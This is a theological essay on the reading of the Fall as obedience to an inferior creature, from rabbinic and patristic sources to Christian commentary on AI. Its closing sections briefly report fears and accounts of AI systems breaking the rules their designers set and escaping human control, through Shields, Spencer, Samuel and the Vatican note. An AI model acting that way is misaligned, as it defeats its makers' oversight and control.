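The French commentator Rashi (1040–1105) applied the saying to animals. In his note on Genesis 1:26, included in Sefaria's *Some Jewish Texts on Gen 1:26-30*, he writes that a worthy person rules the beasts and cattle, but an unworthy one sinks below them, "and the beast will rule over him". Generations of Jews learned the idea in this form because nearly every traditional edition of the Hebrew Bible includes Rashi's commentary.

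Rashi's sentence describes the human falling below the animal more bluntly than anything in Genesis 3. But he is commenting on chapter 1, the remark applies to anyone at any time, and he does not mention Eve or the serpent. He also says that people lose their rank because they behave badly, whereas on the inversion reading giving up their rank is the bad behaviour.

Maimonides, the twelfth-century Jewish philosopher, argues in his *Guide for the Perplexed* that the verse about dominion describes the nature God gave humans, not the purpose for which he made them. He compares someone who confuses the two to a person who thinks his country chose its king in order to guard his house from thieves. The king does protect the house, but that is not why he is king. On this view, a human who let an animal take charge would be acting against human nature but would not be abandoning the purpose of human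 existence. Someone who holds the functional reading of the image of God would judge the failure more severely.

In the Babylonian Talmud (Sanhedrin 59b), the rabbis place the serpent under human rule while discussing whether God let Adam eat meat. One argument that Adam could eat it, quoted in Sefaria's *Noah and his Changing Diet*, is that God gave humans dominion over the fish, the birds and every creeping thing. The reply is that dominion meant putting animals to work, and that the creeping things include the serpent. In his tenth-century *Commentary* on Genesis, Se‘adya Ga’on also explained dominion in practical terms, drawing on the technology of his time.

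The Talmud cites Rabbi Shimon ben Menasya to show that a snake could be put to work. He laments the serpent as "a great attendant that has been lost to the world", in the translation given by Nefesh, a network of Orthodox Jewish mental health professionals. He says that if God had not cursed it, every Jew would have had two good snakes to send north and south for pearls and gems. An owner could also have put a strap under a snake's tail and used it to haul earth to his garden.

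The same lament appears in Avot de-Rabbi Natan, a rabbinic companion to the Mishnah's tractate of moral sayings, just after a much darker picture of the serpent. In the English version in New Light Congregation's *The Fall of the Serpent* (2023), the serpent plans to kill Adam, marry Eve, walk upright, eat the world's delicacies and become "king of the whole world". God answers each ambition with a matching penalty, so the serpent becomes the most cursed of the animals instead of their king and eats dirt instead of delicacies.

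These rabbis think of the scene in terms of rank, and they picture a servant trying to take over the house. They see the serpent as the rebel, and the lesson they draw is regret at losing such useful help. Rabbi Shimon does not blame anyone for listening to a servant, and he thinks an intelligent serpent that kept taking orders would have been a fine thing to own.

### Chrysostom and Eve's servant

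In his *Homilies on Genesis*, preached in Antioch towards the end of the fourth century, John Chrysostom blames Eve for obeying a subordinate. He tells his congregation that at first no animal frightened the humans, and even the savage ones accepted human rule as tame animals do now. He then asks Eve whether the one who advised her shared her nature. It did not; it was "one of the servants placed by providence under your authority", yet she gave its advice more weight than the Creator's command.

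Chrysostom states the inversion reading in full here, and he also explains how the advice worked on Eve. He asks why she had never noticed the tree's appeal before, and answers that fear of God's command had kept her from any such idea. She had "eyes for the tree" only when the serpent told her that she would come to no harm and would even be God's equal. On this account, the serpent gave her the desire for the fruit as well as an excuse to eat it. Chrysostom is guessing at her thoughts, but his explanation fits the order of events in the chapter.

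Chrysostom thinks Eve should not have had the conversation at all. She should have called the serpent a cheat and walked off, or talked to her husband instead. Ansell, by contrast, sees no sin in hearing the animal out. Chrysostom's objection rests partly on the serpent's rank, but also on its misquoting of God, which could have told Eve from its first question that it meant to deceive her. He does not consider a truthful serpent, which would have been harder to object to.

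He also finds an offence against rank in the curse on the serpent. In his version, God adds that the serpent had presumed to talk with a rational being. He compares its punishment to that of the devil, whom God threw out of heaven for wanting a higher place. None of this is in the Hebrew, and his need to add it suggests that God's speech in Genesis does not make the point by itself.

Chrysostom uses the argument mainly against women. He believed that God had made Eve her husband's equal and had given her the same control over everything. In his account, God makes her husband her master because she left him to talk with the serpent and failed to govern an animal. God tells her, "since you did not know how to rule, learn well how to be ruled".

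Chrysostom makes the argument more sharply in a later sermon on 1 Timothy 2, where he has to explain why Paul says that Adam was not deceived. He answers that being fooled by a fellow human is different from being fooled by "an inferior and subordinate animal", and that only the second counts as deception. On this reading, Eve was deceived because she believed the serpent, while Adam gave in to an equal. From this Chrysostom concludes that women must keep silent in church and may not teach, since "the woman taught once, and ruined all".

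Chrysostom's argument is bad even on his own terms. He asks what Eve's mistake has to do with other women, and replies that Paul wrote "the woman" rather than "Eve", and that "the sex is weak and fickle". His conclusion about women therefore rests on a low opinion of them that he already held, since the serpent's rank would prove nothing about anyone but Eve.

Chrysostom also contradicts himself about Adam. In the Genesis sermons he tells Adam that he "inverted the proper order", because a husband is the head and Adam let the head follow the body. But when he explains Eve's punishment, he says that God put her under her husband only after the sin, so there was no ranking between them for Adam to invert. In the sermon on 1 Timothy, where it helps his argument for Adam's adviser to be an equal, he treats Eve as one. His argument about the serpent does not depend on any of this, since both humans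 outranked the serpent, and a modern reader can accept it without the rest. But the clearest ancient statement of the inversion reading came with an argument for keeping women quiet.

### Augustine, Aquinas and Calvin

In the Latin West, the most influential account of the reversal came from Augustine, the North African bishop who wrote *The City of God* in the early fifth century. In Book XIII he explains that Adam and Eve became ashamed of their bodies because the soul had refused to serve God above it and so lost control of the body below it. In Book XIV he calls this a fitting punishment, since disobedience was punished with disobedience. His main example is sexual desire, which comes and goes regardless of what a person wants.

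The principle is that whoever disobeys a superior loses the obedience of inferiors. It resembles Philo's idea of the beasts in the soul and Chrysostom's description of the soul as a queen whom people have pulled off her throne and made to obey the flesh. Augustine adds an account of divine justice that explains why the penalty takes this form. But he gives the crime a different name, pride. He argues in Book XIV that the couple would never have done the evil deed if they had not already begun to be proud, which for him means wanting to be one's own source and ruler instead of holding on to God.

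In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas applied Augustine's principle to the animals. In the first part of his *Summa Theologiae* (question 96, article 1), he argues that Adam ruled them before he sinned. God punished human disobedience by making creatures disobey humans, he reasons, so nothing naturally subject to Adam can have disobeyed him before the Fall. He also appeals to the order of nature, in which the higher governs the lower, as plants live off the soil, animals live off plants, and humans use both.

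This is the created order that the inversion reading requires. But Aquinas holds that animals began to disobey humans only after the sin, as a punishment for it, and when he discusses the sin in a later part of the *Summa*, he too identifies it as pride. In his view, the couple wanted a likeness to God beyond what was proper to them. He does not argue that they sinned by submitting to a lower creature, although his premises would have supported that argument.

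John Calvin, the French Reformer, did argue in his commentary on Genesis (1554, at 3:1) that Adam and Eve submitted to a creature they were meant to rule. He writes that they knew God had put all the animals under them, and still let one of their own slaves lead them into rebellion. Every animal they saw should have reminded them of God's authority and generosity. They ought to have punished the serpent when it turned against its Creator, but instead, against all lawful order, they made themselves its subjects. He regards this as the worst kind of ingratitude. Kline and Beale, who think that Adam should have judged the serpent, belong to the same Reformed tradition, so their reading develops an old one.

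Even Calvin traces the Fall to unbelief rather than to the reversal of rank between humans and animals. In his *Institutes*, his main work of theology, he accepts Augustine's view that pride was involved but argues that unbelief came first. The woman stopped trusting what God had said, and ambition and disobedience followed. The serpent's low rank makes her unbelief more disgraceful, because she doubted God on the word of a creature meant to serve her, but she would still have been guilty of not believing God if an angel had told her the same thing.

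### The devil behind the serpent

Calvin described the serpent as a slave, but he thought that Satan spoke through it. The same idea appears in Augustine, Chrysostom and the *Apocalypse of Moses*. Pirkei de-Rabbi Eliezer, an early medieval Jewish retelling of biblical history, has a version in which the wicked angel Samael rides the serpent as a man rides a horse.

The usual starting point for this tradition is the Wisdom of Solomon, where death enters the world through the devil's envy (2:24). Chrysostom quotes the verse when he describes Eve's fall. Koning suggests it may refer to the envy the devil stirred up in Cain, the first murderer, though he acknowledges that most scholars still connect it with Eden. If he is right, the idea that the devil was in the garden may be later than people usually suppose, but it would still be older than any of the Christian writers who called the serpent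 Eve's servant.

Augustine inadvertently raises a difficulty for reading the Fall as obedience to a creature humans were meant to rule. In Book XIV of *The City of God*, he writes that the devil took control of the serpent through his angelic presence and superior nature and used it as a tool. A fallen angel is still an angel by nature, and in Christian thought angels stand above humans. On that view, Eve was taking advice from a being superior to her by nature, though much more wicked.

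Chrysostom and Calvin can answer that Eve did not know this. She thought she was talking to a snake, so she was willing to put a snake's word above God's, whoever was behind it. Chrysostom never says so, but his sermon is consistent only on this reading, because within a few pages he calls the serpent a mere instrument and the adviser a servant. The defence is reasonable, since someone who gives her house keys to a man she takes for the gardener has trusted a gardener too far, even if he turns out to be a burglar. But it changes the charge. Eve is now at fault for how she treated an apparent inferior, and the created order was reversed only as far as she could tell.

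The reading of the Fall as obedience to a lesser creature does not fit one ancient version of the story. In chapter 17 of the *Apocalypse of Moses*, Eve sees Satan "like an angel", leaning over the garden wall and singing hymns, and answers his first questions before he speaks to her through the serpent. She would therefore have had good reason to think he was her superior. Koning, following Jan Dochhorn, treats these lines as a later addition. If so, a copyist found it more believable that Eve would listen to an angel than to a snake.

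Adam is a further problem for reading the Fall as obedience to the serpent. Augustine thought Adam ate because he could not bear to be parted from Eve and misjudged how severely God would treat the sin, not because he believed the serpent's promise. Chrysostom thought Adam gave way to Eve, his equal. Both thought only Eve believed the serpent. Yet Paul, whom both followed, says in Romans 5 that sin came into the world through Adam.

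## From obeying an animal to obeying things people make

Chrysostom and Calvin blamed Eve for obeying an animal. Their complaint does not obviously extend to things people make, since Genesis 1 lists no artefacts among the creatures. Theologians who make the connection usually do so through idolatry, and their main text is the first chapter of Paul's letter to the Romans, written in the 50s AD.

### Paul on serving the creature

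Paul accuses people of turning away from a God they could have known through the world he made. In the World English Bible's *Letter to the Romans*, they "traded the glory of the incorruptible God" for images of a mortal human, birds, four-footed animals and creeping things (1:23), and they "worshiped and served the creature rather than the Creator" (1:25). People make these images, but Paul still counts honouring them as serving the creature, so he groups made things with living things, in contrast to God. A reader who accepts this grouping can easily extend an argument about animals to artefacts.

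Scholars disagree about whether Paul also thought that idolaters had given up their rule over the animals. In a 1960 article, the New Testament scholar Morna Hooker argued that he modelled the passage on Adam. First Things' *Adam in Romans 1* highlights her observation that Paul altered Psalm 106:20. The psalm recalls the golden calf at Mount Sinai, and in the Greek version the Israelites swap their glory for the likeness of an ox. Paul replaces the ox with a human and then a list of animals in the order of Genesis 1. He also puts the words "likeness" and "image" side by side, much as Genesis 1:26 does. Scriptural Mormonism's *Note on Romans 1:22-23* (2023) lists another argument for the link to Adam, that people who claim wisdom and become fools (1:22) resemble Adam and Eve, who ate to become wise.

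Haley Goranson Jacob takes the argument from shared wording further in a 2018 book, excerpted in Scriptural Mormonism's *Haley Goranson Jacob on Romans 1:23* (2022). She counts five Greek words that Romans 1:23 shares with Genesis 1:26-28, one of them in a slightly different form. In her view, the glory people exchanged was their own, the honour of ruling creation for God. She argues that idolaters therefore give up their rule, and quotes another scholar: "we became sub-human".

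Jacob gives the best argument that Paul saw idolatry as a reversal of rank. She thinks he was alluding to the grant of dominion in Genesis 1, and she denies that he had the serpent, the tree or the disobedience of Genesis 3 in mind.

The Catholic commentator Joseph Fitzmyer also denies that Romans 1:23 echoes Genesis 1. In an extract in Scriptural Mormonism's *Leon Morris and Joseph Fitzmyer on Romans 1:23* (2018), he points out that Paul's word for "likeness" is not the one in Genesis 1:26. Both of Paul's words, "likeness" and "image", occur in the Greek of Deuteronomy 4:16-18, where Moses forbids Israel to make images of people and animals. The animal names are ordinary vocabulary, and Fitzmyer asks how else Paul could have expressed such things. Paul's description also matched real practice, since Egyptians worshipped Horus as a hawk and Atum as a serpent.

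Fitzmyer's explanation is simpler, because Deuteronomy 4 is about making images and Genesis 1 is not. The order of the animals slightly favours Hooker, since Moses mentions land animals before birds, while Paul, like Genesis 1, puts birds first. The psalmist wrote that people exchanged "their glory", and Paul changed this to the glory of God, which would be odd if he meant human honour, as Jacob argues.

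In *Adam in Romans 1* (Patheos, 2009), the theologian Peter Leithart accepts Adam as a model for the fall into idolatry that Paul describes. But he thinks Hooker fails to find Paul's whole sequence, from idolatry to sexual sin to general wickedness, in Genesis 3, and he faults her for neglecting Israel's fall at Sinai.

Paul may have encountered the idea of animals ruling humans in a source other than Genesis. Levison (2004), in *Adam and Eve in Romans 1.18–25 and the Greek Life of Adam*, compares Paul's chapter with the *Apocalypse of Moses*, the retelling in which a beast attacks Seth. He finds that in both texts people trade God's glory for mortality and "natural dominion for unnatural subservience to animals". He grants that these features do not specifically characterise Genesis 1-3. Because the date of the *Apocalypse of Moses* is uncertain, the comparison can show that the two texts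 share ideas, but not that Paul had read the other work.

### The work of human hands

Paul inherited his scorn for images from the psalms and prophets. The writer of Psalm 115, which the Vatican quotes when it compares AI with idols, calls the gods of other nations silver and gold, the work of human hands. They have mouths but cannot speak, and eyes but cannot see, and the people who make and trust them become like them. In Isaiah 44 a man cuts down a tree and burns half of it to warm himself and cook his dinner. He carves the rest into a god and asks it to save him, without stopping to think that it is the same wood he burned.

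The Wisdom of Solomon mocks a woodcutter who makes an idol from a knotty leftover piece of wood, in lines that the commentator Leon Morris quotes in Scriptural Mormonism. The woodcutter paints the wood red to cover the blemishes and fixes it in a niche so that it won't fall over. He then begs this dead thing for life, and asks it for a good journey though it cannot take a step. Two chapters later, the book argues that people rank above the objects they worship because people have life and the objects never did (15:17).

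That argument gives a reason to place artefacts below humans, a reason that Genesis lacks. In Genesis 1, humans rule the other creatures because God put them in charge, whereas an idol is lower than humans because a human made it and it is dead. Psalm 8 suggests a further reason. God gives humans rule over the works of his hands, so they presumably also rule the works of their own, though the psalmist does not draw this conclusion.

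The claim that worshippers come to resemble their idols means that they lose ability as well as rank. In Church Anew's *Imagine*, Walter Brueggemann applies it to a neighbour who has accepted a world in which nobody expects her to act. He does not call her an idolater, but he sees in her the passivity that the psalmist attributes to people who trust idols, and contrasts it with the freedom of those who worship a free God. The comparison is apt, but resignation has many other causes, and the psalm offers no way to distinguish them.

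### Adam as an idolater

Beale (2008), in *We Become What We Worship*, applies the psalmist's principle to the whole Bible and finds its first case in Eden. He sums up the principle as "What we revere, we resemble, either for ruin or restoration" (quoted in a Christianity Today sermon illustration). His argument starts from Isaiah 6, where the people hear and see without understanding, and he concludes that they have become as deaf and blind as their idols.

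According to a 2024 review in *Artistic Theologian*, the chapter on Eden in Beale's *We Become What We Worship* identifies Adam's sin as idolatry rather than pride, the usual diagnosis. Adam, whom Beale regards as the garden's guard, chose not to revere God and let the serpent rule him. As evidence, Beale argues that Adam stopped reflecting God, at least in part, and began to reflect the character of the serpent, a liar and deceiver. *Modern Reformation*'s review of the same book adds that Israel's punishment for idolatry, exile, repeated the expulsion from the garden.

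The resemblance is weak. Adam blames the woman when God questions him, but what he says is true, since she gave him the fruit and he ate it. Frightened people make excuses even if they have worshipped no one. The parallel with exile shows that the biblical writers connected the loss of Eden with Israel's loss of its land. But the prophets threaten exile for cheating the poor as well as for idolatry, so the shared punishment doesn't show that Adam's offence was idolatry.

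Beale's definition of idol worship raises a larger difficulty. Desiring God's *When People Look Like Satan* quotes the definition as "revering anything other than God". Beale adds that "at the least" Adam's allegiance had shifted from God to himself. But Augustine called that shift pride, and it can be described without the serpent. If Beale wants the serpent to be the idol, his best evidence is that the couple did what it suggested.

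Other writers describe the same events without referring to an idol. The commentary in Bible Gateway's *The fall of man* traces the sin to a desire for self-determination, by which man "becomes his own authority". Even Catechesis' *Genesis 3 in the Letter to the Romans*, which sets out Hooker's case, acknowledges that Genesis does not explicitly mention idolatry. It relies on Paul's definition in Romans 1:25, which would cover anyone who puts a creature in the Creator's place.

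The Old Testament scholar Christopher J. H. Wright tries to keep both descriptions. In *Our Attraction to Idols Remains the Same, Even When the Names Change*, an interview with Reese, he traces all idolatry to Genesis 3. He says that humans, having dethroned God, either submit to something within the created order or assert their own moral autonomy. Wright's "or else" leaves open which happened in the garden, whereas Beale's reading requires submission and Augustine's requires autonomy.

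A definition of idolatry broad enough to include self-rule soon includes nearly everything. One writer in Christianity Today calls Americans' allegiance to independence idolatrous and takes the Statue of Liberty, modelled on a Roman goddess, as its symbol. If depending on nobody and depending on a snake are both idolatry, then calling something idolatry no longer explains what was wrong with listening to an inferior.

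### Bonhoeffer on technology

The German theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer connected Genesis with technology in his Berlin lectures of winter 1932-33, published as *Creation and Fall*. He was commenting on the image of God in Genesis 1, not on the serpent, and he understood that image as a kind of freedom. In a sentence quoted in Patheos' *Creation and Fall by Dietrich Bonhoeffer*, he describes people as free for God and for one another, and free from the creature in having dominion over it. On this view, people controlled by the world have lost part of their likeness to God, even if they feel powerful.

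Bonhoeffer thought humans had come to be ruled by what they were meant to rule. In a passage quoted in First Things' *Modernity thesis revisited*, he compares modern people to the revellers on Walpurgis Night, the witches' festival in Goethe's *Faust*. They think they are making the move when something else is moving them. He goes on to say that the world rules humankind, and that technology is the means by which the earth "seizes hold of humankind and masters it".

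In the extract in *Dietrich Bonhoeffer on Technology* (2010), Bonhoeffer says people fail to rule because they do not know the world as God's creation and because they seize dominion instead of accepting it as a gift. "There is no dominion without serving God," he writes, and whoever loses one loses the other. He adds that people who lose God and their brothers and sisters also lose the earth.

Bonhoeffer's account differs from the inversion reading because it begins with people grabbing power. Their subjection follows from that, much as Augustine thought the body's disobedience followed from the soul's. Bonhoeffer does not accuse anyone of deferring to a machine. He thinks the earth rules people through technology, so he does not cast the machine as the serpent either. The passage gives a theological explanation of why technology masters people, but no examples or other evidence that it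 does.

The *First Things* essay comes closer to the argument about artefacts. Its author had long doubted the French writer Jacques Ellul's claim that technology enslaves people. Bonhoeffer persuades him that the claim may be partly true, and he suggests that "enslavement" to "the products of our own hands" is one aspect of slavery to sin. The second phrase recalls the psalmist's description of idols and does not appear in Bonhoeffer's passage.

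### Wright on surrendered authority

In *The Day the Revolution Began* (2016), the New Testament scholar N. T. Wright gives an account of how something lower than humans could come to rule them. He objects to telling the story of Eden as a moral test that humans failed. According to Jesus4u's chapter-by-chapter summary of the book, his alternative is a "covenant of vocation", in which God made humans to bring his wise rule to creation and to bring creation's praise back to him.

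In passages collected in Goodreads' *The Day the Revolution Began Quotes*, Wright argues that humans then turned this vocation upside down by giving worship and allegiance to forces within the creation they were responsible for. He calls this idolatry. In giving up their calling, humans "handed our power and authority to nondivine and nonhuman forces", which then went out of control. His examples of these forces are money, sex and power, with a darker accusing force behind them all. He sees slavery and death as direct consequences of idolatry, not penalties that God could have set differently.

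An idol can master its worshippers without any power of its own if they lend it theirs, which answers the objection to Psalm 115 that a block of wood cannot master anybody. Christopher Wright similarly describes ancient gods as "human constructs to which people attribute power and authority", and adds that they still affected their worshippers' social, economic and political lives. Money, for example, does nothing by itself, but people will arrange their whole lives around it.

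Still, the forces N. T. Wright describes, such as money, do not give advice. He builds his case more on Paul and on Israel's calling to be a royal priesthood than on the conversation with the snake. His agreement with Jacob about surrendered rule is also weaker evidence than it seems, because he supervised her 2016 doctoral thesis, *Re-examining the Goal of Salvation*, in which she argued that God made Adam to have dominion as his deputy.

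### The serpent and the idol compared

The carver in Isaiah 44 and the couple in Genesis 3 both give God's authority to a part of the world they should have governed, and both are worse off for it. Whether they are guilty of the same fault depends on how much the differences between the two cases matter.

The serpent talks and gives the woman a reason to eat, and part of what it promises comes true. Psalm 115 mocks idols that can do none of this. That mockery doesn't apply to a creature that argues well, and the woman who listens to one is less foolish than a man who prays to an idol made from the same wood he burns.

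Some prophets do mention people who take advice from things humans have made. Hosea complains that Israel consults a piece of wood and gets oracles from a stick (4:12), and Habakkuk calls an idol a "teacher of lies" (2:18). These verses are closer to Eden than the psalm is, since someone may act on the supposed answer. But that answer comes from a priest or from the inquirer's own wishes, whereas the serpent, as Chrysostom noticed, gave Eve a thought she had not had.

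The idolater also has less excuse than Eve. She had to judge the claims of another creature with a mind of its own, while he needs only to remember that he made the idol himself. Isaiah pictures him unable to see that he is holding a lie in his right hand (44:20).

Nobody in Genesis 3 bows to the serpent or asks it for help. A reader commenting on *Dietrich Bonhoeffer on Technology* quotes Luther's *Large Catechism*, which defines a god as whatever people expect all good from and run to in all distress. By that test Eve's god might be wisdom, or her own judgment, but hardly the serpent. Beale could answer that obeying a creature against God is worship in practice, and that Paul writes of people who "served" the creature as well as worshipping it. But Paul's Greek verb, *latreuō*, normally means religious service, so it does not clearly cover following a creature's bad advice.

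The comparison is weakest on rank. The first image in Paul's list is of a human being, who does not rank below the worshippers, and in Deuteronomy 4:19 Moses also forbids worship of the sun, moon and stars. Idolatry is wrong in these texts because the thing worshipped is not God, so bowing to an angel would be wrong too. The idol's low rank makes the act ridiculous, much as Calvin thought the serpent's low rank made Eve's unbelief more disgraceful. Romans 1 therefore supports the charge that people gave God's place to something else, whether an animal or an artefact. It gives much less support to the charge that they listened to an inferior.

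In the Hebrew Bible, God tells Moses to make a bronze serpent and set it on a pole, and Israelites dying of snakebite look at it and live (Numbers 21). Centuries later, King Hezekiah breaks it in pieces because their descendants are making offerings to it (2 Kings 18:4), although it ranks no lower than it did when God told people to look at it.

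## What religious writers say about obeying AI

Christian writers who apply the Eden story to AI disagree about which part AI plays. Some compare it to the serpent, some to the fruit, and some to a new Adam who disobeys its makers. Other Christian writers leave Eden aside and call AI an idol. The comparison determines who is at fault. People can obey a serpent or an idol but not a fruit, and if AI is Adam, the machine is the sinner and its makers are in God's position.

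Timothy Dalrymple, who ran the evangelical magazine *Christianity Today* until 2025, comes very close to saying that people are obeying what they should rule. In *When We Make Intelligence in Our Image*, published there, he writes that humans are meant to be "stewards over the works of our hands, not subject to them". Some of his friends in Silicon Valley talk about submitting to a superintelligent AI because they expect it to run their lives better than they could. He thinks this sounds very much like worship.

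Dalrymple's wording is close to Psalm 8, but the psalmist gives humans rule over the works of God's hands. Dalrymple extends that rule to the works of human hands without arguing for the extension. He mentions Genesis 1-3 in the same essay, but for a different worry, that an intelligence people had made might rebel against them as they rebelled against God. He discusses both the reversal of rank and the Fall but does not connect them.

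### The voice of the serpent

Religious writers who compare AI to the serpent usually mean that AI deceives people. A 2026 article in the British newspaper Evangelicals Now discusses a scripted exchange in which someone asks a lifelike woman whether she is real, and she asks whether it matters if they can't tell. The writer hears "the voice of the serpent" in her question and answers that it does matter, because a simulated person is a lie and the idea of one comes from "the father of lies". Jesus uses that name for the devil in John's Gospel, so this serpent is a fallen angel, not an animal that Eve outranked. The objection also has little force against a chatbot that plainly tells users it is a machine, however closely they follow its advice.

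Kyle (2026), in *Beware the serpent in the machine*, worries that teenagers, who crave human connection, are "easily seduced by a synthetic, readily accessible alternative". He thinks AI affects not only their thinking but also their spirituality, their convictions and the way they interpret truth. In one respect this would leave them worse off than Eve. She knew God's command before the serpent spoke and could have weighed its words against it, as Ansell thinks she should have. A fourteen-year-old who has formed her convictions partly in conversation with a machine has less to weigh the machine's words against. But Kyle's charge of seduction could also apply to a charming adult.

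A writer for the Substack newsletter The Cross and The Code comes closer to discussing obedience. The writer notes that the serpent in Genesis came with a question rather than horns and fangs, and argues that AI likewise looks like a helper, as did every idol Israel made. If the church stays silent, the writer says, the surrounding culture will "let the algorithm decide what is good and what is true". The newsletter's examples include churches experimenting with AI-generated sermons, children "raised by algorithmic suggestions" and companies that use predictive software to hire.

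Of the serpent comparisons, this one has the most to do with *deference*, which means replacing one's own judgment with another's without weighing the reasons for it. But it fits Genesis 3 rather awkwardly. If Dumbrell is right about the knowledge of good and evil, Adam and Eve seized the right to decide what is good, whereas people who leave the decision to an algorithm give that right away. The newsletter writer could reply that both take the decision away from God. That seems to be the main complaint, since the writer objects to innovation without conscience or "the fear of the Lord". The writer considers the digital revolution dangerous because it has "no moral compass", which is a different fault from ranking below humans.

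### The fruit and the new Adam

The comparison of AI with the fruit rests on the serpent's promise that whoever ate it would be like God. On a podcast about AI, Radiant Church Visalia connects the technology with an inherent human desire to be "like God". The church urges listeners to trust God over human inventions, and to distinguish using technology for good from trusting it for salvation. Mentioning the desire to be like God isn't necessarily a reference to Eden, since Hess finds the same ambition in the story of the tower of Babel.

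The Indian theologian Vinay Samuel, a founder of the Oxford Centre for Mission Studies, also sees an ancient urge "to play God" in AI-driven technology (*AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues*, Christian Daily International, October 2026).

These warnings fit the wording of Genesis 3 better than the serpent comparisons do, because Adam and Eve want to be like God. But the warnings concern people who want godlike power, and those are more often the builders of AI than its users. Someone who asks a chatbot how to word a difficult letter is not seeking that power. The warnings also compare AI to the fruit, which gives no advice, so a person who took the comparison seriously would have a reason not to build certain machines but hardly any reason to distrust what they recommend.

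Nick Spencer, a senior fellow at the Christian think tank Theos, casts AI as Adam in *Rebellious Creation* (2025). He is responding to a BBC radio discussion in which Joanna Shields, a former senior figure at Google and Facebook, said that AI might be the first technology able to be malevolent in itself. She feared that a superintelligent model could decide to do something other than what its makers programmed. Spencer writes that he isn't sure he has heard a better summary of the creation and the Fall for a long time.

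Spencer compares humans making AI to God making humans. In both cases, the maker exists on a different plane from its creation, and signs of the maker are everywhere in that creation although nobody can find the maker there. He imagines a newly conscious AI undergraduate that doubts Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist often called the godfather of AI, ever existed, because it can't see him anywhere. The created thing is supposed to be good and to do useful work in the right hands, but it grows confident in its own intelligence and does what it was told not to do. Spencer wonders whether people would treat such a creature as graciously as God treated them, though in January 2025 he thought the prospect unlikely.

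By October 2026, Samuel could draw on accounts of AI systems breaking the rules their designers had set. In a paper for a webinar held by the Evangelical Fellowship of India, he compared these accounts with the Bible's story of human disobedience. He also explicitly described the reversal of rank, saying that technology is now in danger of ruling the people it was meant to serve. But in Christian Daily International's report, he applies the parallel with human disobedience to the machines' behaviour, not to the people who let machines rule them. Dalrymple separates the two ideas in the same way.

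Making AI the new Adam supports one step of the argument about AI, that an artefact ranks below its maker as humans rank below God. It helps much less with obedience, because the wrongdoer in this version is the machine. A machine that did everything its makers wanted would be innocent even if millions of people deferred to it. In the Eden story, a person taking orders from AI would correspond to God taking orders from Adam. The comparison also gives humans God's part, which Samuel warns them against wanting.

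### An idol that answers

The most authoritative religious statement on AI as an idol is in the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence by two Vatican departments, which Pope Francis approved. It begins with Genesis, where God makes people in his image and calls them to "till" and "keep" the earth (2:15). According to the note, people do this by using their intelligence to guide creation towards the purpose God gave it. Science and technology are part of that work, so AI can be part of a responsible answer to that calling.

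The Vatican departments then describe how people might lose their place in this arrangement. Humans give AI systems their goals, but as the systems learn more independently, people may become less able to control them. The departments say society is increasingly ceding control of the world's resources to machines. In their view, anyone who uses AI for a task and follows its results remains responsible for the power they have delegated, and should avoid depending on AI too much for decisions. Near the end of the note, they quote the Russian philosopher Nicolas Berdyaev, who thought it "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine".

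All of this concerns human rule and its neglect, but the word "idolatry" applies only when people put an artefact in God's place. The Vatican singles out people who turn to AI for meaning or fulfilment and regard it as an "Other" greater than humanity, with which they can share existence and responsibilities. Ordinary use of AI is far from this, but Dalrymple's friends, who want a superintelligence to guide their lives, would probably fit the description.

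Psalm 115 mocks idols because they have mouths and cannot speak. The Vatican argues that AI may be more seductive than those idols because it can "speak", or at least gives the illusion of speaking. To place humans above AI, it cites the Wisdom of Solomon, which argues that living people stand above their lifeless idols. It adds that AI is only a pale reflection of humanity. People design it, produce the material that trains it, prompt it and keep it running with their labour.

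The departments write that people who worship AI are ultimately worshipping "humanity itself", which thereby "becomes enslaved to its own work". A commentator in the Catholic publication Missio Dei considers this perhaps the most consequential lesson of the note, and Dalrymple quotes the same lines. Self-worship looks more like pride than like submission to something lower, and the enslavement follows from it. Augustine and Bonhoeffer give the same order of events. The passage refers to the golden calf, the psalm, an image in Revelation that is made to speak, and the Wisdom of Solomon, but not to Eden.

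The Vatican's note does cite Paul's complaint that people exchanged God's glory for images, which some scholars connect with Adam. It applies the complaint to people who let interactions with technology replace their relationships with God and others, and so risk ending up with "a lifeless image". This fits a lonely person who treats a chatbot as a companion better than someone who follows a chatbot's advice. Paul's idolaters gave up something living for something dead, but a person can take a machine's advice on a tax return without giving up a relationship.

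### Tools and taskmasters

Miles DeBenedictis, a pastor who also builds AI products, offers a test for telling good uses of AI from bad ones in *Tools, Not Taskmasters*, an essay on his Substack newsletter, pastormiles. He argues from Psalm 8 and Genesis 1:28 that humans rule as God's deputies, with a dominion they neither earned nor seized. Authority therefore runs "from God, through humanity, to creation", and he thinks this direction matters most. The grant covers fish, birds, livestock and the earth but not other people, so anyone who reduces a person to a managed resource has corrupted it.

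From this he derives a single question to ask of any AI system in use, which is whether it extends a person's capacity to rule creation or transfers rule over persons to the system or the people who control it. He sorts uses of AI into three classes.

- **Creative extension.** A writer drafts faster, a pastor researches the background to a sermon, or a developer writes code that would have taken a team of ten. The person directs the work and can do more than before.
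- **Surveillance and scoring.** A system tracks people's behaviour, scores their compliance or decides what they may have access to. Power moves up from the person to the system and its operators.
- **Labour extraction.** An employer uses AI to replace workers instead of helping them, and the owners keep the gains.

He admits that most real cases are mixed. A hospital may use AI both to speed up diagnosis, which extends a doctor's abilities, and to score patients for treatment by their predicted social value. The Vatican note adds another reason for his unease about scoring. It quotes Pope Francis's warning against letting algorithms judge people by processing their past behaviour, because people can change and an algorithm may leave no room for mercy.

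Labour extraction fits the test least well. A worker who loses her job to a machine is no longer under its control or her employer's, so it is hard to see how anyone has gained rule over her. The plough, one of DeBenedictis's examples of a good tool, also put people with spades out of work. His complaint about who keeps the gains may be fair, but it concerns distribution rather than rule.

DeBenedictis's essay is the most developed attempt to apply the created order to AI, but it isn't quite an argument about obeying an inferior. In his account of Eden, the serpent began with a "redirection of trust", away from the Creator and towards a false promise of "autonomous sovereignty", so the couple wanted independence. For the reversal of the created order, he relies mainly on Isaiah 14, where a speaker says "I will" five times and ends by promising to be like the Most High. He takes the speaker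 to be Lucifer, who wanted the authority God had delegated to humans. The prophet addresses these lines to the king of Babylon, and the link with Satan is a later interpretation. A human tyrant would suit the essay better, since it mostly criticizes people and institutions with too much control over others.

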